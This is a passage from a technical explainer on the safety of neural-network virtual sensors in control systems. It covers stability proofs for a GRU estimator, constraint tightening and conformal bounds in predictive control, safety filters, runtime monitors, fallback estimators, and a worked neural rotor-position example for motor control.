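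### Sectors and functions that always decrease

Lur'e-type analysis can take into account whether an estimate is too high or too low. The engineer separates the linear part of the loop from its nonlinear functions and confines each function to a *sector*, the region between two straight lines through the origin. In the example, the nonlinear function is the estimate $\varphi(x)$. If it always lies between $cx$ and $dx$, then $x'$ lies between $(1.1-0.6c)x$ and $(1.1-0.6d)x$. The deviation dies out for every function in the sector if $c$ is above 0.17 and $d$ is below 3.5. It therefore dies out even if the estimate is three times the true value, but grows if the estimate is 85% too low. For the inconclusive case with $\delta=0.9$, showing that the estimate never falls below a fifth of the true value would be enough.

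With several states, the engineer looks for a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. For the one-state loop without a fixed error, $V=x^2$ is enough, because $\rho=0.56$ cuts it to at most about 31% of its value at each step. For larger systems, software searches a family of candidates for $V$ with adjustable coefficients. Requiring $V$ to decrease for every function in the sector gives a *linear matrix inequality*, in which the unknown coefficients appear only linearly and which standard solvers can handle. If the solver finds suitable coefficients, the loop is stable. If it finds none, the loop may still be stable, because the family may be too narrow or the sector too wide.

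### A recurrent virtual sensor in the loop

Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, apply this method to a virtual sensor with memory. A common recurrent design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates its memory $h$ by

$$h_{\text{new}}=(1-z)\odot h_{\text{old}}+z\odot\tilde h$$

where $\tilde h$ is a proposed new memory, $z$ is a *gate* that sets how much of it to adopt, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The gate itself depends on the input and the old memory. Each product therefore depends on several changing quantities, while this form of Lur'e analysis needs nonlinear functions of one variable each.

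Hilgert and Schwung replace $z$ with constants set during training, which makes the memory update linear in $h_{\text{old}}$ and $\tilde h$. They keep a second gate, but the network adds its output instead of multiplying by it. This gate's sigmoid function does not pass through the origin, so they rewrite it as $\sigma(q)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(q/2)$. The only nonlinear functions left in the network are then tanh functions. Each has a value between 0 and its input and a slope between 0 and 1, and the controller's output limits meet the same conditions.

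They then write the plant, the controller and the network as one linear system connected to these functions. Their Lyapunov function is

$$V=\tilde x^\top P\tilde x+2\sum_i Q_i\int_0^{q_i}\varphi_i(s)\,ds+2\sum_i\tilde Q_i\int_0^{q_i}\left(\xi s-\varphi_i(s)\right)ds$$

Here $\tilde x$ combines the states with the inputs $q_i$ and outputs of the nonlinear functions $\varphi_i$, and $\xi$ is the upper slope of the sector. The integrals use the shape of each function, so the test rejects fewer stable loops than one with a quadratic term alone. According to the theorem, which comes from earlier control research, if a solver finds $P$, $Q$, $\tilde Q$ and three more diagonal matrices that satisfy the matrix inequality, the loop is *globally asymptotically stable*, so it returns to equilibrium from every starting state. The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed and that the linear matrices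 describe the plant exactly.

The simpler gate seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On NASA's turbofan data, where the task is to predict an engine's remaining life, the modified network had an average root-mean-square error of 20.65 time steps, compared with 19.41 for a standard GRU and 21.24 for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another gated design. These averages cover all completed trials of a search for good settings, so they are weak evidence of how the best version of each design would compare.

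The control example is a linearised boiler with three states and three actuators. A network with three hidden units estimates one output from the states and commands, and a proportional-integral controller with limited output uses this estimate. Hilgert and Schwung report that the solver confirmed global asymptotic stability "within the numerical tolerances of the solver", which they set to $10^{-5}$. In simulation, the loop behaved much as it did without the virtual sensor.

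The printed equations do not support this result. They treat the controller's input as an external signal and never connect it to the outputs of the plant and the network. The plant matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, so without feedback one of the boiler's states would stay where it started instead of returning to equilibrium. The printed system therefore cannot be globally asymptotically stable. The software may include the connection that the paper omits, or the solver may have accepted a solution that misses the strict inequality by less than its tolerance. An assessor would need the complete matrices and a separate check of the solution to confirm that the example is stable.

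Larger networks are also an obstacle because they add unknown entries to $P$. It has 378 with three hidden units and would have about 55,000 with 64, given the same plant and controller. Hilgert and Schwung acknowledge that this growth may limit the method and suggest splitting the inequality into smaller ones that a computer can solve in parallel.

### Learned models in predictive control

In *model predictive control*, the controller uses a model of the machine to choose the sequence of commands predicted to best meet the control objective while staying within all limits. It applies the first command, then repeats the calculation at the next step. Gordon, Winkler and colleagues (2023) ran such a controller on a real engine, with an LSTM as the model.

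Optimisation makes the model's errors more dangerous. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, warn that planners may exploit a learned model's inaccuracies and so behave unsafely. Suppose cylinder pressure may rise by at most 10 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, and at one injection timing the model predicts 8 when the true value is 12. If this timing makes up one test sample in 1,000, it adds only 0.004 bar per degree to the mean error. But if the model also predicts the lowest fuel consumption there, the optimiser will keep selecting that timing. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform in the control loop. Even in autonomous racing, where learned vehicle models are common, *CAPE* (2026) found no systematic evaluation of how the choice of model affects different controllers.

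*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Control* (Bedei, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a predictive controller on an engine that no longer matched its model. The researchers ran one cylinder of a 4.5-litre Cummins diesel engine on diesel and hydrogen. A network with seven hidden layers predicted the load, the nitrogen oxide emissions and the fastest pressure rise in each cycle. The controller, running on a Raspberry Pi, chose when to inject the diesel and how long to inject each fuel, with limits on the commands and the predicted outputs. The researchers trained the network at a fuel pressure of 1,000 bar, then lowered the pressure to 800 bar to imitate an ageing injector.

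The network had no input for fuel pressure, so the controller kept injecting too little fuel. The root-mean-square error in load was 0.57 bar over a load profile between 4.5 and 9 bar. The researchers then added a second network that adjusted the load target. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. After 112,000 combustion cycles of training, the error was 0.44 bar, about 23% lower. In two parts of the test, the second network raised the target further, but this had no effect because the injection durations had already reached their limits.

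Bedei and colleagues report that the predictive controller kept the pressure rise constrained, but they give no count of violations. They also warn that the controller's constraints may no longer be accurate after such a change. The controller applies the limit to the model's predicted pressure rise, which can be wrong for the same reason as the predicted load. The change here was probably in the safe direction, since lower fuel pressure means less diesel per injection. But an injector that delivers too much diesel could push the true pressure rise above the limit while the prediction stays below it. They also give no load error at the original 1,000 bar, so it is unclear how much of the 0.57 bar error came from the mismatch.

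### Tightening the limits

A predictive controller can allow for errors by planning with stricter limits than the real ones, a method called *constraint tightening*. The simplest case is a network that imitates the controller's commands. If an actuator accepts commands between −10 and 10 and the network's error is at most 0.5, the engineer restricts the controller's commands to between −9.5 and 9.5. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that the network's commands then stay within the actuator's range.

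Limits on the machine's state are harder to protect, because a model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses the bound

$$\|e_t\|\le\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}L^{\,t-1-j}\,\|\Delta_j\|$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the model's error at step $j$ and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of a single prediction step. If every step adds 0.1 and $L=1.1$, the bound is 1.6 after 10 steps and 5.7 after 20. In the paper's own application, a simple car model used while tyre forces stay linear, doubling the horizon quadruples the required margin. A margin can become so wide that no permitted plan is left.

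Engineers can also set the margins from measured errors. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) explains that tight mathematical bounds are difficult to obtain for a learned model with a long input history. It runs the model several steps ahead and uses the observed errors to set a separate margin for each step.

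Srinivasan and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, which turns errors measured on data kept out of training into a limit on new errors that holds with a stated probability. With 399 measured errors, a new error is no larger than the largest of them with a probability of at least 399/400, or 99.75%. Over 20 steps, the chance that any error exceeds the limit is therefore at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. The calculation requires the new case to come from the same conditions as the 399, and a controller that selects its own commands can violate this. The researchers therefore give more weight to data close to the planned state and command, and subtract a correction from the guaranteed probability. The correction depends on the machine's true behaviour, which the engineer does not know exactly. They tested the method on a simulated car and quadcopter.

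Some controllers allow a small probability of exceeding a limit in return for better performance. Chen, Kluge and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Generative Uncertainty*, trained a model of the prediction errors on measured residuals for an engine whose fuel ignites by compression alone. In simulation, their controller reduced variation in combustion timing by more than 28% and load error by more than 26% compared with conventional predictive controllers. A safety engineer has to convert the allowed probability into a rate. At 1,800 revolutions per minute, a four-stroke cylinder completes 54,000 cycles per hour, so a 1% chance per cycle would mean 540 violations per hour.

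### Reachability analysis and safety filters

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could enter under any permitted error. In the one-state loop with $\rho=0.56$, a deviation of at most 1 becomes at most 0.572 after one step and 0.332 after two. If none of these ranges crosses a safety limit, no permitted error can cause a violation.

The calculation can also run backwards from the safety limit to find the states from which a controller can still keep the system within that limit. If the command cannot exceed 0.6 in size, those are the states with a deviation of at most 6. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends this calculation to nonlinear machines, usually on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives this growth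 as the reason researchers now train networks to approximate the result. Such an approximation needs its own evidence.

A *safety filter* uses the safe set to check each command before it reaches the actuator. Suppose $x=5.8$ and a learned controller proposes $u=-0.1$. The next deviation would be 6.28, which is too large to recover from, so the filter changes the command to −0.38, which gives exactly 6. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance. At every step, it searches for a back-up sequence of commands that leads to a known safe region, and it changes the proposed command as little as necessary. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses the same approach because calculating safe sets in advance scales poorly.

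If a filter uses the virtual sensor's estimate, an error in that estimate can make it allow an unsafe command. For example, if the estimate is 5.5 when the true deviation is 5.8, the filter predicts a next deviation of $1.1\times5.5-0.1=5.95$ and allows the command, but the deviation becomes $1.1\times5.8-0.1=6.28$. The filter therefore has to test the worst state that the estimate's error allows, or use physical sensors instead.

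Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, filtered a learned controller's commands on a half-litre research engine, where one unsuitable command can cause severe damage. Before the engine executes a command, their monitor checks it against the most similar stored cases, a nearest-neighbour method. The monitor uses cylinder pressure and an electrical signal from the combustion, both measured every cycle. The controller learned on the engine itself and reached a load error of 0.1374 bar, comparable to other neural controllers. This shows that such a filter can run in real time, but a nearest-neighbour check lacks the mathematical guarantee of a correctly calculated safe set.

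### Conditions outside the proofs

Every result above depends on a model of the machine. If $a$ is really 1.5 instead of 1.1, $\rho$ rises from 0.56 to 0.96, and the eventual bound rises from 0.027 to 0.3. At $a = 1.6$ the test fails. The engineer can repeat the calculation for a range of values; for $a$ between 1.0 and 1.2, the worst bound is about 0.035. This covers errors in the model's parameters but not effects the model leaves out, such as the flexing of a shaft it treats as rigid. Likewise, a proof for a linearised boiler model does not cover the nonlinear boiler that the model approximates.

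The proofs also assume that the software runs on time. The loop still settles if an overloaded processor holds each command for three steps, but with four steps the deviation changes sign and grows by 32% during each hold. Engineers can include a known delay or hold time in the model, but then they have to show through timing tests on the production processor that the software never exceeds it.

Global asymptotic stability means that the loop eventually settles from any starting state, including one where a restart has left the network with a wrong memory, but it doesn't limit how far the machine deviates before then. If an estimator in the one-state loop returned zero for ten steps, about as long as Hamelbeck and Schiffer's simulated tank estimators took to settle, the deviation would grow by a factor of 2.6.

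A sensor fault can push the estimate's error past the assumed limit. If the fault makes the estimate stick at zero, the controller stops correcting and the deviation grows by 10% per step. Starting from 0.027, the deviation passes 1 after 38 steps, or 0.38 seconds if each step takes 10 milliseconds. If the machine becomes unsafe at a deviation of 1, the system must detect the fault and switch to another estimate within that time. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 studies from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defending against faults with a shared cause.

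## Monitoring the network in operation and switching to a fallback

Finding a stuck estimate and replacing it within 0.38 seconds takes two pieces of software. A separate *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the controller may use an estimate. A *fallback estimator* supplies a simpler estimate, usually from a physical model, when the monitor rejects the network's output.

### What a monitor can check

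The software has no true value to compare with the estimate, so it has to look for indirect signs of an error:

| Check | What the software compares | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range and rate | Each reading with limits on its size and its change per step | A wrong reading that looks plausible |
| Similarity to training data | The current combination of readings with recorded ones | A change in the machine that leaves the readings familiar |
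| Predicted uncertainty | The likely error of the estimate with the error tolerance | An error that all the trained networks share |
| Agreement with a physical model | The network's estimate with a second estimate | An error common to both estimates |

Range and rate checks take little computation and are easy to verify, but a broken sensor often gives believable readings. In the sensor-fault tests by Brandt and colleagues, the most damaging fault on average was a signal stuck at a constant value, which nearly doubled the models' error. The stuck values were at most three standard deviations above the signal's mean, so a range check would pass many of them. A check for signals that stop changing can find this fault, but it must run long enough to distinguish a stuck sensor from steady cruising.

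Similarity checks can find readings that are each within range but rarely or never appear together in the recordings, such as a steering angle to the left and a turning rate to the right at speed. These checks can't find the narrowed injector nozzle described earlier, because the readings still look normal.

An unfamiliar input is also only a weak sign that an estimate is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, added three monitors to a network that finds the runway in images of a landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain, the second compared image properties such as brightness with the training data, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors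 caught almost half of these errors, but they also rejected many images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31.1% of the test set.

These figures imply that only about 24% of the rejected images contained an error, hardly better than the 20% expected from rejecting images at random. When the third monitor was used alone, about 38% of the images it rejected contained an error. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. A virtual sensor with a few signals is easier to monitor than a camera, and the motor case in the next section compares four detectors on such signals.

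The fourth check works only as well as its physical model. Suppose the network's charge estimate is normally within $a$ points of the truth and the physical model is always within $b$ points. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to accept differences of up to $a+b$. The physical model can itself be wrong by $b$ in the same direction, so the largest network error that can pass is

$$(a+b)+b = a+2b$$

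With $a=2$ and $b=3$, that is 8 points, more than the 6-point tolerance in the battery example. The check could enforce the tolerance only if the physical model were accurate to within 2 points.

### Ensembles and conformal intervals

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting weights. The software runs all of them and uses the mean of their outputs as the estimate and the standard deviation $s(x)$ as a sign of uncertainty. Five networks take about five times the memory and computation of one.

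This method assumes that the networks' estimates differ when they are wrong, but they may not if the networks share the same training data and inputs. Five networks trained only on flat roads would all overestimate a car's mass uphill by about the same amount, so their spread would be small. The nine networks that Schäfke and colleagues trained from different starting weights also had almost equally large errors on the van, so an ensemble of them could well have given similar wrong estimates.

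Conformal prediction, introduced above for predictive control, can turn the spread into an interval with a stated probability of containing the true value. For $n$ test cases kept out of training, the engineer divides each error by the ensemble's spread:

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-f(x_i)|}{s(x_i)}$$

The engineer then sorts these ratios. For 95% coverage, $q$ is the ratio in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, which is the 950th of 999. The interval for a new estimate is $f(x)\pm q\,s(x)$. If $q=3$, a spread of 1 point gives an interval of ±3 points. A spread of 2.5 gives ±7.5, which exceeds the 6-point tolerance, so the monitor rejects the estimate. Without the division by $s(x)$, every interval would have the same width, and the monitor would either accept every estimate or reject every one.

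The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the new case and the test cases does not depend on their order. Ageing parts, a different vehicle or a new climate can violate this condition. Successive samples from one journey can also violate it, because neighbouring samples are alike.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% coverage is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of driving is in severe cold and coverage is 99% the rest of the time, coverage in the cold could be as low as 59%. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Coverage was close to 95% overall in three applications, including estimates of cosmic radiation, but intervals tended to miss the true value where the prediction errors were large.

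Averages over time have a similar weakness. A guarantee for each sample allows 5% of an hour's estimates to be outside their intervals. Those three minutes could be consecutive, which would exceed the two minutes allowed in the battery example. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, therefore distinguish coverage at each moment from coverage of a whole trajectory. An engineer can obtain whole-trajectory coverage by using the largest ratio from each journey instead of the ratio from each sample. This makes the intervals wider, and 999 ratios then require 999 journeys.

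Some conformal methods correct their intervals during operation by counting how often the true value falls outside them. Weisman and colleagues point out that this does not work for estimating a hidden state, because the true value never becomes available. A virtual sensor in a customer's car has the same problem, so its intervals depend on the calibration data staying representative.

### Detecting and reacting in time

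ISO 26262 calls the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event the *fault tolerant time interval*. Detection and reaction together have to fit within it:

$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{react}}\le T_{\text{tolerated}}$$

In the one-state loop, the deviation takes 0.38 seconds to reach the unsafe value of 1 after an estimate sticks at zero. Suppose the monitor runs every 50 milliseconds and requires three failed checks in a row. Detection then takes up to 150 milliseconds, and switching might take another 20. By then the deviation has grown to about 0.14, and the controller can still bring it down with an accurate fallback estimate. A monitor that averaged its readings over half a second would be too slow here, though fast enough for the battery charger.

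The reaction lasts until the machine is safe, so it includes the time for a relay to open or for the fallback to correct the motion. The interval must also allow time to handle faults in the electronics. In the safety manual for one of its control chips, Texas Instruments (2024) requires self-tests to run often enough for the chip to detect a fault and reach a safe state within the interval.

Engineers cannot determine the interval as exactly as the formula implies. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that they can record precisely when a fault begins but must judge subjectively when the hazard starts. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard also gives very little guidance on dividing the interval between detection and reaction. If a neural network's estimate is wrong although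 no part has failed, the engineer has to measure the interval from the moment the estimate's error first exceeds its limit.

### The roll-angle study

The most complete example of a monitored virtual sensor discussed here estimates a car's roll angle, or how far the body leans in a turn. Sieberg and Schramm (2022), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Virtual Sensors Based on Artificial Intelligence*, tested it in simulation. A predictive controller used the estimate to adjust two active stabilisers and four dampers, so a wrong estimate would have affected the car's motion.

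The network has four recurrent layers of 129 LSTM units each. It receives the steering-wheel angle, speed, turning rate, and the commands to the stabilisers and dampers. The physical model calculates the torques on the car's body from its weight, springs, dampers and stabilisers, uses them to obtain the roll acceleration, and integrates this twice in steps of one millisecond to get the roll angle. Its only measured input is lateral acceleration, which the network does not use, so a steering sensor fault cannot directly affect both estimates.

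To build the monitor, Sieberg and Schramm divided the range of each network input into segments, which together form a grid, and counted the training samples in each cell. During driving, the software finds the cell that contains the latest inputs and calculates a confidence

$$\tau=\frac{p_c}{p_{\max}}$$

where $p_c$ is the count in that cell and $p_{\max}$ is the largest count in any cell. A cell without training samples has $\tau=0$.

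A Kalman filter then combines the two estimates. It uses the physical model for its prediction and treats the network's output as a measurement. The assumed variances of the prediction and the measurement depend on the confidence:

$$Q=\tau Q_N,\qquad R=(1-\tau)R_N$$

where $Q_N$ and $R_N$ are fixed. In a single step for one quantity, with no variance left from earlier steps, the network's weight is

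$$K=\frac{Q}{Q+R}=\frac{\tau Q_N}{\tau Q_N+(1-\tau)R_N}$$

If $Q_N=R_N$, this is $\tau$. A confidence of 0.3 would give the network 30% of the weight and the physical model 70%.

In a running filter, variance left from earlier steps raises the network's weight above $\tau$ and keeps it from falling to zero as soon as $\tau$ does. If the remaining variance is a quarter of $R_N$ and the angle is constant, the next weights are 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. Sieberg and Schramm report that the estimate relied entirely on the physical model after each fault, so the effect was probably small in their tests. An engineer can avoid it by skipping the network's correction whenever $\tau=0$.

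For the fault tests, the simulated car drove clockwise at 90 km/h around a circle of 100 m radius. Sieberg and Schramm altered the steering signal in three ways, each starting after ten seconds. In the first test, the signal drifted by 3.5° per second. In the second, it was wrong by 165° for five seconds, which made the network estimate a lean to the wrong side. In the third, it failed completely. Each time, the confidence fell to zero and the combined estimate followed the physical model, which the fault had not affected.

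They also simulated a lap of the Hockenheimring racetrack without a sensor fault. The root-mean-square errors in the paper's results table were:

| Estimate | Error in radians | Error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0093 | 0.53 |
| Physical model | 0.0056 | 0.32 |
| Combined | 0.0047 | 0.27 |

The paper's text gives 0.0047 for both the physical model and the combined estimate. This must be a misprint, because the text also reports an improvement of about 16%, which matches the table. The network's inputs were unfamiliar for most of the lap, so the combined estimate relied mainly on the physical model, and the network improved it in the parts where the network was better than the physical model.

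The three faults were easy for this monitor to find. A 165° offset is almost half a turn of the steering wheel, and a missing signal can be detected without comparing it with training data. A small bias is harder to detect because it can leave the inputs in the same cell. Suppose a cell covers steering angles from 80° to 100° and has half as many training samples as the fullest cell, so that $\tau=0.5$. If the true angle is 90° and the sensor reads 95°, the cell doesn't change and the confidence remains 0.5. If the bias shifts the network's estimate by 0.6°, the combined estimate in the single-step case shifts by 0.3°, which is more than its average error over the whole lap.

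The same calculation shows why a drift takes time to detect. At 3.5° per second, a reading that starts in the middle of this cell needs almost three seconds to leave it, and the next cell may also be full of training samples. Narrower cells would react sooner, but halving their width along all three inputs would create eight times as many cells to fill with training samples. The method never compares the two estimates, so even a large disagreement between them does not lower the confidence. A limit on that disagreement would be simple to add.

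The confidence also measures how common a condition was in training, not how accurate the network is there. If the cell for straight driving has 100,000 samples and the cell for a bend has 2,000, the confidence in the bend is only 0.02, although 2,000 samples may be plenty. Recording another 100,000 samples of straight driving would halve the confidence in the bend to 0.01 without making the network worse there.

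All three fault tests altered the steering signal. If the accelerometer failed instead, the physical model would be wrong, and the monitor does not check the physical model. The study therefore shows that the combination can handle large steering faults in a simulated car, but it does not support the claim that a valid estimate is always available.

### Bosch's guarded architecture

Suppliers are now proposing similar designs for whole vehicles. Bosch's *Virtual Redundancy*, a white paper from July 2026, suggests replacing some backup sensors with neural estimates derived from signals such as wheel speed and camera data. An independent monitor checks whether the inputs are within the validated operating domain and how uncertain the network's output is. If either check fails, a limiting function switches to a fallback, such as a physics-based estimator or a reduced operating mode. It also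 brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk state*, such as a controlled stop.

Bosch explicitly bases the safety argument on the whole arrangement rather than on the network's performance alone. This is sensible and matches how Skoglund and colleagues divided safety requirements between network and monitor. However, the white paper is a company's proposal and includes no test results, alarm thresholds or rates of missed errors. Bosch claims up to 30% less safety hardware but does not publish its method, name a vehicle, list the removed parts or say what it compared them with, so the figure cannot be checked. The saving would also depend on how much hardware the monitor and fallback need, and on whether one failed wheel-speed sensor could disable several virtual sensors at once.

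### What the fallback has to guarantee

A fallback can be less accurate than the network, but it has to keep the machine safe whatever state it is in when the switch happens. Suppose a rotor's magnets tolerate 150 °C, the network is accurate to within 5 degrees and the fallback to within 20. The controller can let the estimated temperature reach 145 °C with the network but only 130 °C with the fallback. If the monitor rejects the network at 145 °C, the controller has to cut power immediately. If heat stored in the windings would still warm the rotor by 3 degrees after the cut, the limit in normal operation has to be lowered to 142 °C.

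The fallback also needs to run continuously, because a Kalman filter that starts only after the alarm needs time to settle. The filter's stated uncertainty needs checking too, because Weisman and colleagues note that its confidence region can be unreliable when its model doesn't match the real system, even if the estimate is accurate.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this requirement into the controller. They define a *recovery set* of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. At every step, their predictive controller accepts a command only if the machine could still reach the recovery set even if the network failed next. In one simulation, a drone had to land if it lost a trustworthy position estimate, but part of the ground was unsafe. The drone landed in the unsafe area when its controller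 looked for a landing plan only after the failure. With their controller, it slowed down before the unsafe area and crossed only once it had a plan for landing safely on the other side.

They also tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway using a neural network trained on 40,000 camera images from clear mornings. The fallback was to brake to a stop. With the monitor calibrated on 100 runs and the allowed failure probability set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the tests. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would have failed without braking.

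This guarantee requires recorded examples of the network failing. For the monitor to miss at most one failure in 1,000, the engineer needs at least 1,000 recorded failures, because with fewer the method can meet that limit only by always raising an alarm. The failures must also be recorded under the same conditions as in operation. If a virtual sensor seldom fails, collecting enough failures could be harder than training the network.

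If the monitor can identify the faulty signal, the software can sometimes repair the input and keep using the network. Brandt and colleagues tested a network trained with signals randomly missing. When they replaced the faulty signal with its mean value from the training data, the network's error rose by only 3.4% on average. But they assumed a perfect fault detector, and this kind of training made the network less accurate when there were no faults. For tyre temperature, their results imply that the fault-free error rose by about 23%.

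### False rejections and repeated switching

A monitor that runs ten times per second and wrongly rejects one estimate in 1,000 causes 36 false rejections per hour. If it requires three rejections in a row before switching to the fallback, and the errors are independent, false switches occur about once in 28,000 hours. In practice they are much more frequent, because an unusual but harmless condition usually lasts longer than three checks. The two extra checks also take 0.2 seconds, more than half the time available in the one-state loop.

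Another way to reduce false rejections is to check for danger directly. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a safety violation. Their monitor predicts the machine's path and raises an alarm if that path would break a safety rule, such as avoiding a collision. For a virtual sensor, this would mean accepting an uncertain estimate of rotor temperature while the rotor is cold and rejecting an equally uncertain one near the magnets' temperature limit. This approach also requires evidence that the predictions are reliable.

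When the network's uncertainty is close to the threshold, the monitor may switch back and forth. Each switch makes the estimate jump, and the controller reacts to the jump as if the machine had moved. Rapid switching can even make a loop unstable when both estimates are safe on their own. Take a machine with two deviations, $x$ and $y$, which change at each step as follows:

$$\text{network: }(x,y)\to(2y,\,0)\qquad\text{fallback: }(x,y)\to(0,\,2x)$$

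Either rule alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. Alternating between them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), so the deviation doubles at every step.

The usual remedy is to make it harder to return to the network than to reject it. The monitor might reject an estimate when its uncertainty exceeds 6 points and accept the network again only after the uncertainty has stayed below 4 for ten seconds. A stricter rule keeps the fallback until the next restart. The method of Sinha and colleagues also does not permit a return after a failure. Gradual blending, as in the roll-angle study, avoids a sudden jump if the confidence changes smoothly, but in that study the confidence can jump whenever the inputs enter a new cell. Blending also keeps a faulty estimate partly in use for longer, so the blending time counts towards the reaction time.

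### When the fallback is already good enough

If the fallback is safe by itself, adding a network and a monitor may seem pointless, and some evidence supports this view. *Design of Low-Cost Vehicle Roll Angle Estimator Based on Kalman Filters* reports that its filters' average errors, between 0.1 and 2.2 degrees, were small enough for roll stability control. The filters were less precise than neural estimators, but they were less sensitive to noise and needed no training. On the racetrack, Sieberg and Schramm's physical model was more accurate than their network.

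The network can make the machine perform better than the fallback, which only has to be safe. In the rotor example, the network lets the motor run up to 15 degrees hotter and so deliver more power. How much the driver benefits depends on how often the monitor accepts the network's output. If it does so for 99% of driving time, the driver gets almost all of the extra power. At 59%, the share of images accepted in the runway test, the motor would keep losing that power, and the simpler design would probably be better.

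The reply also assumes that the fallback is adequate wherever it may be needed. For the sideslip angle, *A Robust Hybrid Observer for Side-slip Angle Estimation* (2023) explains that physical models lose accuracy when the tyres' behaviour becomes highly non-linear. This happens in harsh manoeuvres, which stability control is meant to handle and which are rare in recordings of ordinary driving. The monitor could then reject the network just when the physical model is least accurate. The designer would have to either limit the car's speed or steering response before the tyres reach that state, or show with tests and error bounds that the network is accurate enough there.

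## A worked case: a neural rotor-position sensor for an electric motor

The chipmaker Infineon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS have applied most of these steps to one virtual sensor, from setting an error tolerance to adding a runtime monitor. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates a motor's rotor position, which saves the cost and space of a position sensor. The paper gives most of its limits and results as numbers, so readers can check whether each step follows from the one before.

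### From currents and voltages to an angle

In a permanent-magnet motor, currents in fixed coils create a magnetic field that pulls the rotor's magnets round. For a given current, the torque is greatest when this field points 90° ahead of the magnets, so the controller has to turn the field in step with the rotor. To do this, *field-oriented control* uses the rotor angle to split the measured currents into two parts, one along the magnets' field and one at right angles to it. The second part produces the torque. The controller uses the angle again to convert its voltage commands into commands for the coils.

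If the angle is wrong by $\delta$, a current $i$ meant only to produce torque has a torque-producing component of $i\cos\delta$. An error of 3° reduces the torque by 0.14%, and an error of 60° halves it. At 90° there is no torque, and beyond that the torque reverses. These are *electrical* degrees, with 360° for each pair of magnetic poles, so a motor with four pole pairs goes through four electrical cycles per revolution. Scholz and colleagues do not say whether their limits are in electrical or mechanical degrees, but electrical degrees are more likely because the controller works with them.

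The currents and voltages contain the angle because the turning magnets induce a voltage in the coils. The three coil currents add up to zero, so two numbers describe them completely. The *Clarke transformation* calculates these as components along two fixed directions at right angles, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$i_\alpha=i_a,\qquad i_\beta=\frac{i_a+2i_b}{\sqrt3}$$

Subtracting the voltage that the coils' resistance $R$ and inductance $L$ account for leaves the induced voltage:

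$$v_\alpha-Ri_\alpha-L\frac{di_\alpha}{dt}=-\omega\psi\sin\theta,\qquad v_\beta-Ri_\beta-L\frac{di_\beta}{dt}=\omega\psi\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the rotor angle, $\omega$ its rate of change and $\psi$ the strength of the magnets' field in the coils. An observer would use these equations directly, whereas the network learns the relationship from examples. It outputs $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ because these change smoothly, while the angle jumps from 360° to 0° once per cycle. The squares of the two outputs should also add up to 1, which provides a simple check. A wrong angle can still pass this check.

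The induced voltage is proportional to speed, so Scholz and colleagues use the network only at higher speeds. An error of 0.5 V in the voltage signal can shift the calculated angle by about 3° when the induced voltage is 10 V, and by 14° when it is 2 V. At standstill, the induced voltage contains no information about the angle.

The network's voltage inputs are commands that the controller calculated using an earlier angle estimate. An error in that estimate can therefore return to the network through the voltages as well as the currents. The loop is more direct in MathWorks' *Neural Network Based Position Estimation for Field-Oriented Control of PMSM*, a programming example for the same family of Infineon chips, where the network receives its own previous sine and cosine estimates as inputs. During training it receives the true previous values instead, so it isn't trained to recover from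 its own errors.

### From a speed limit to an angle limit

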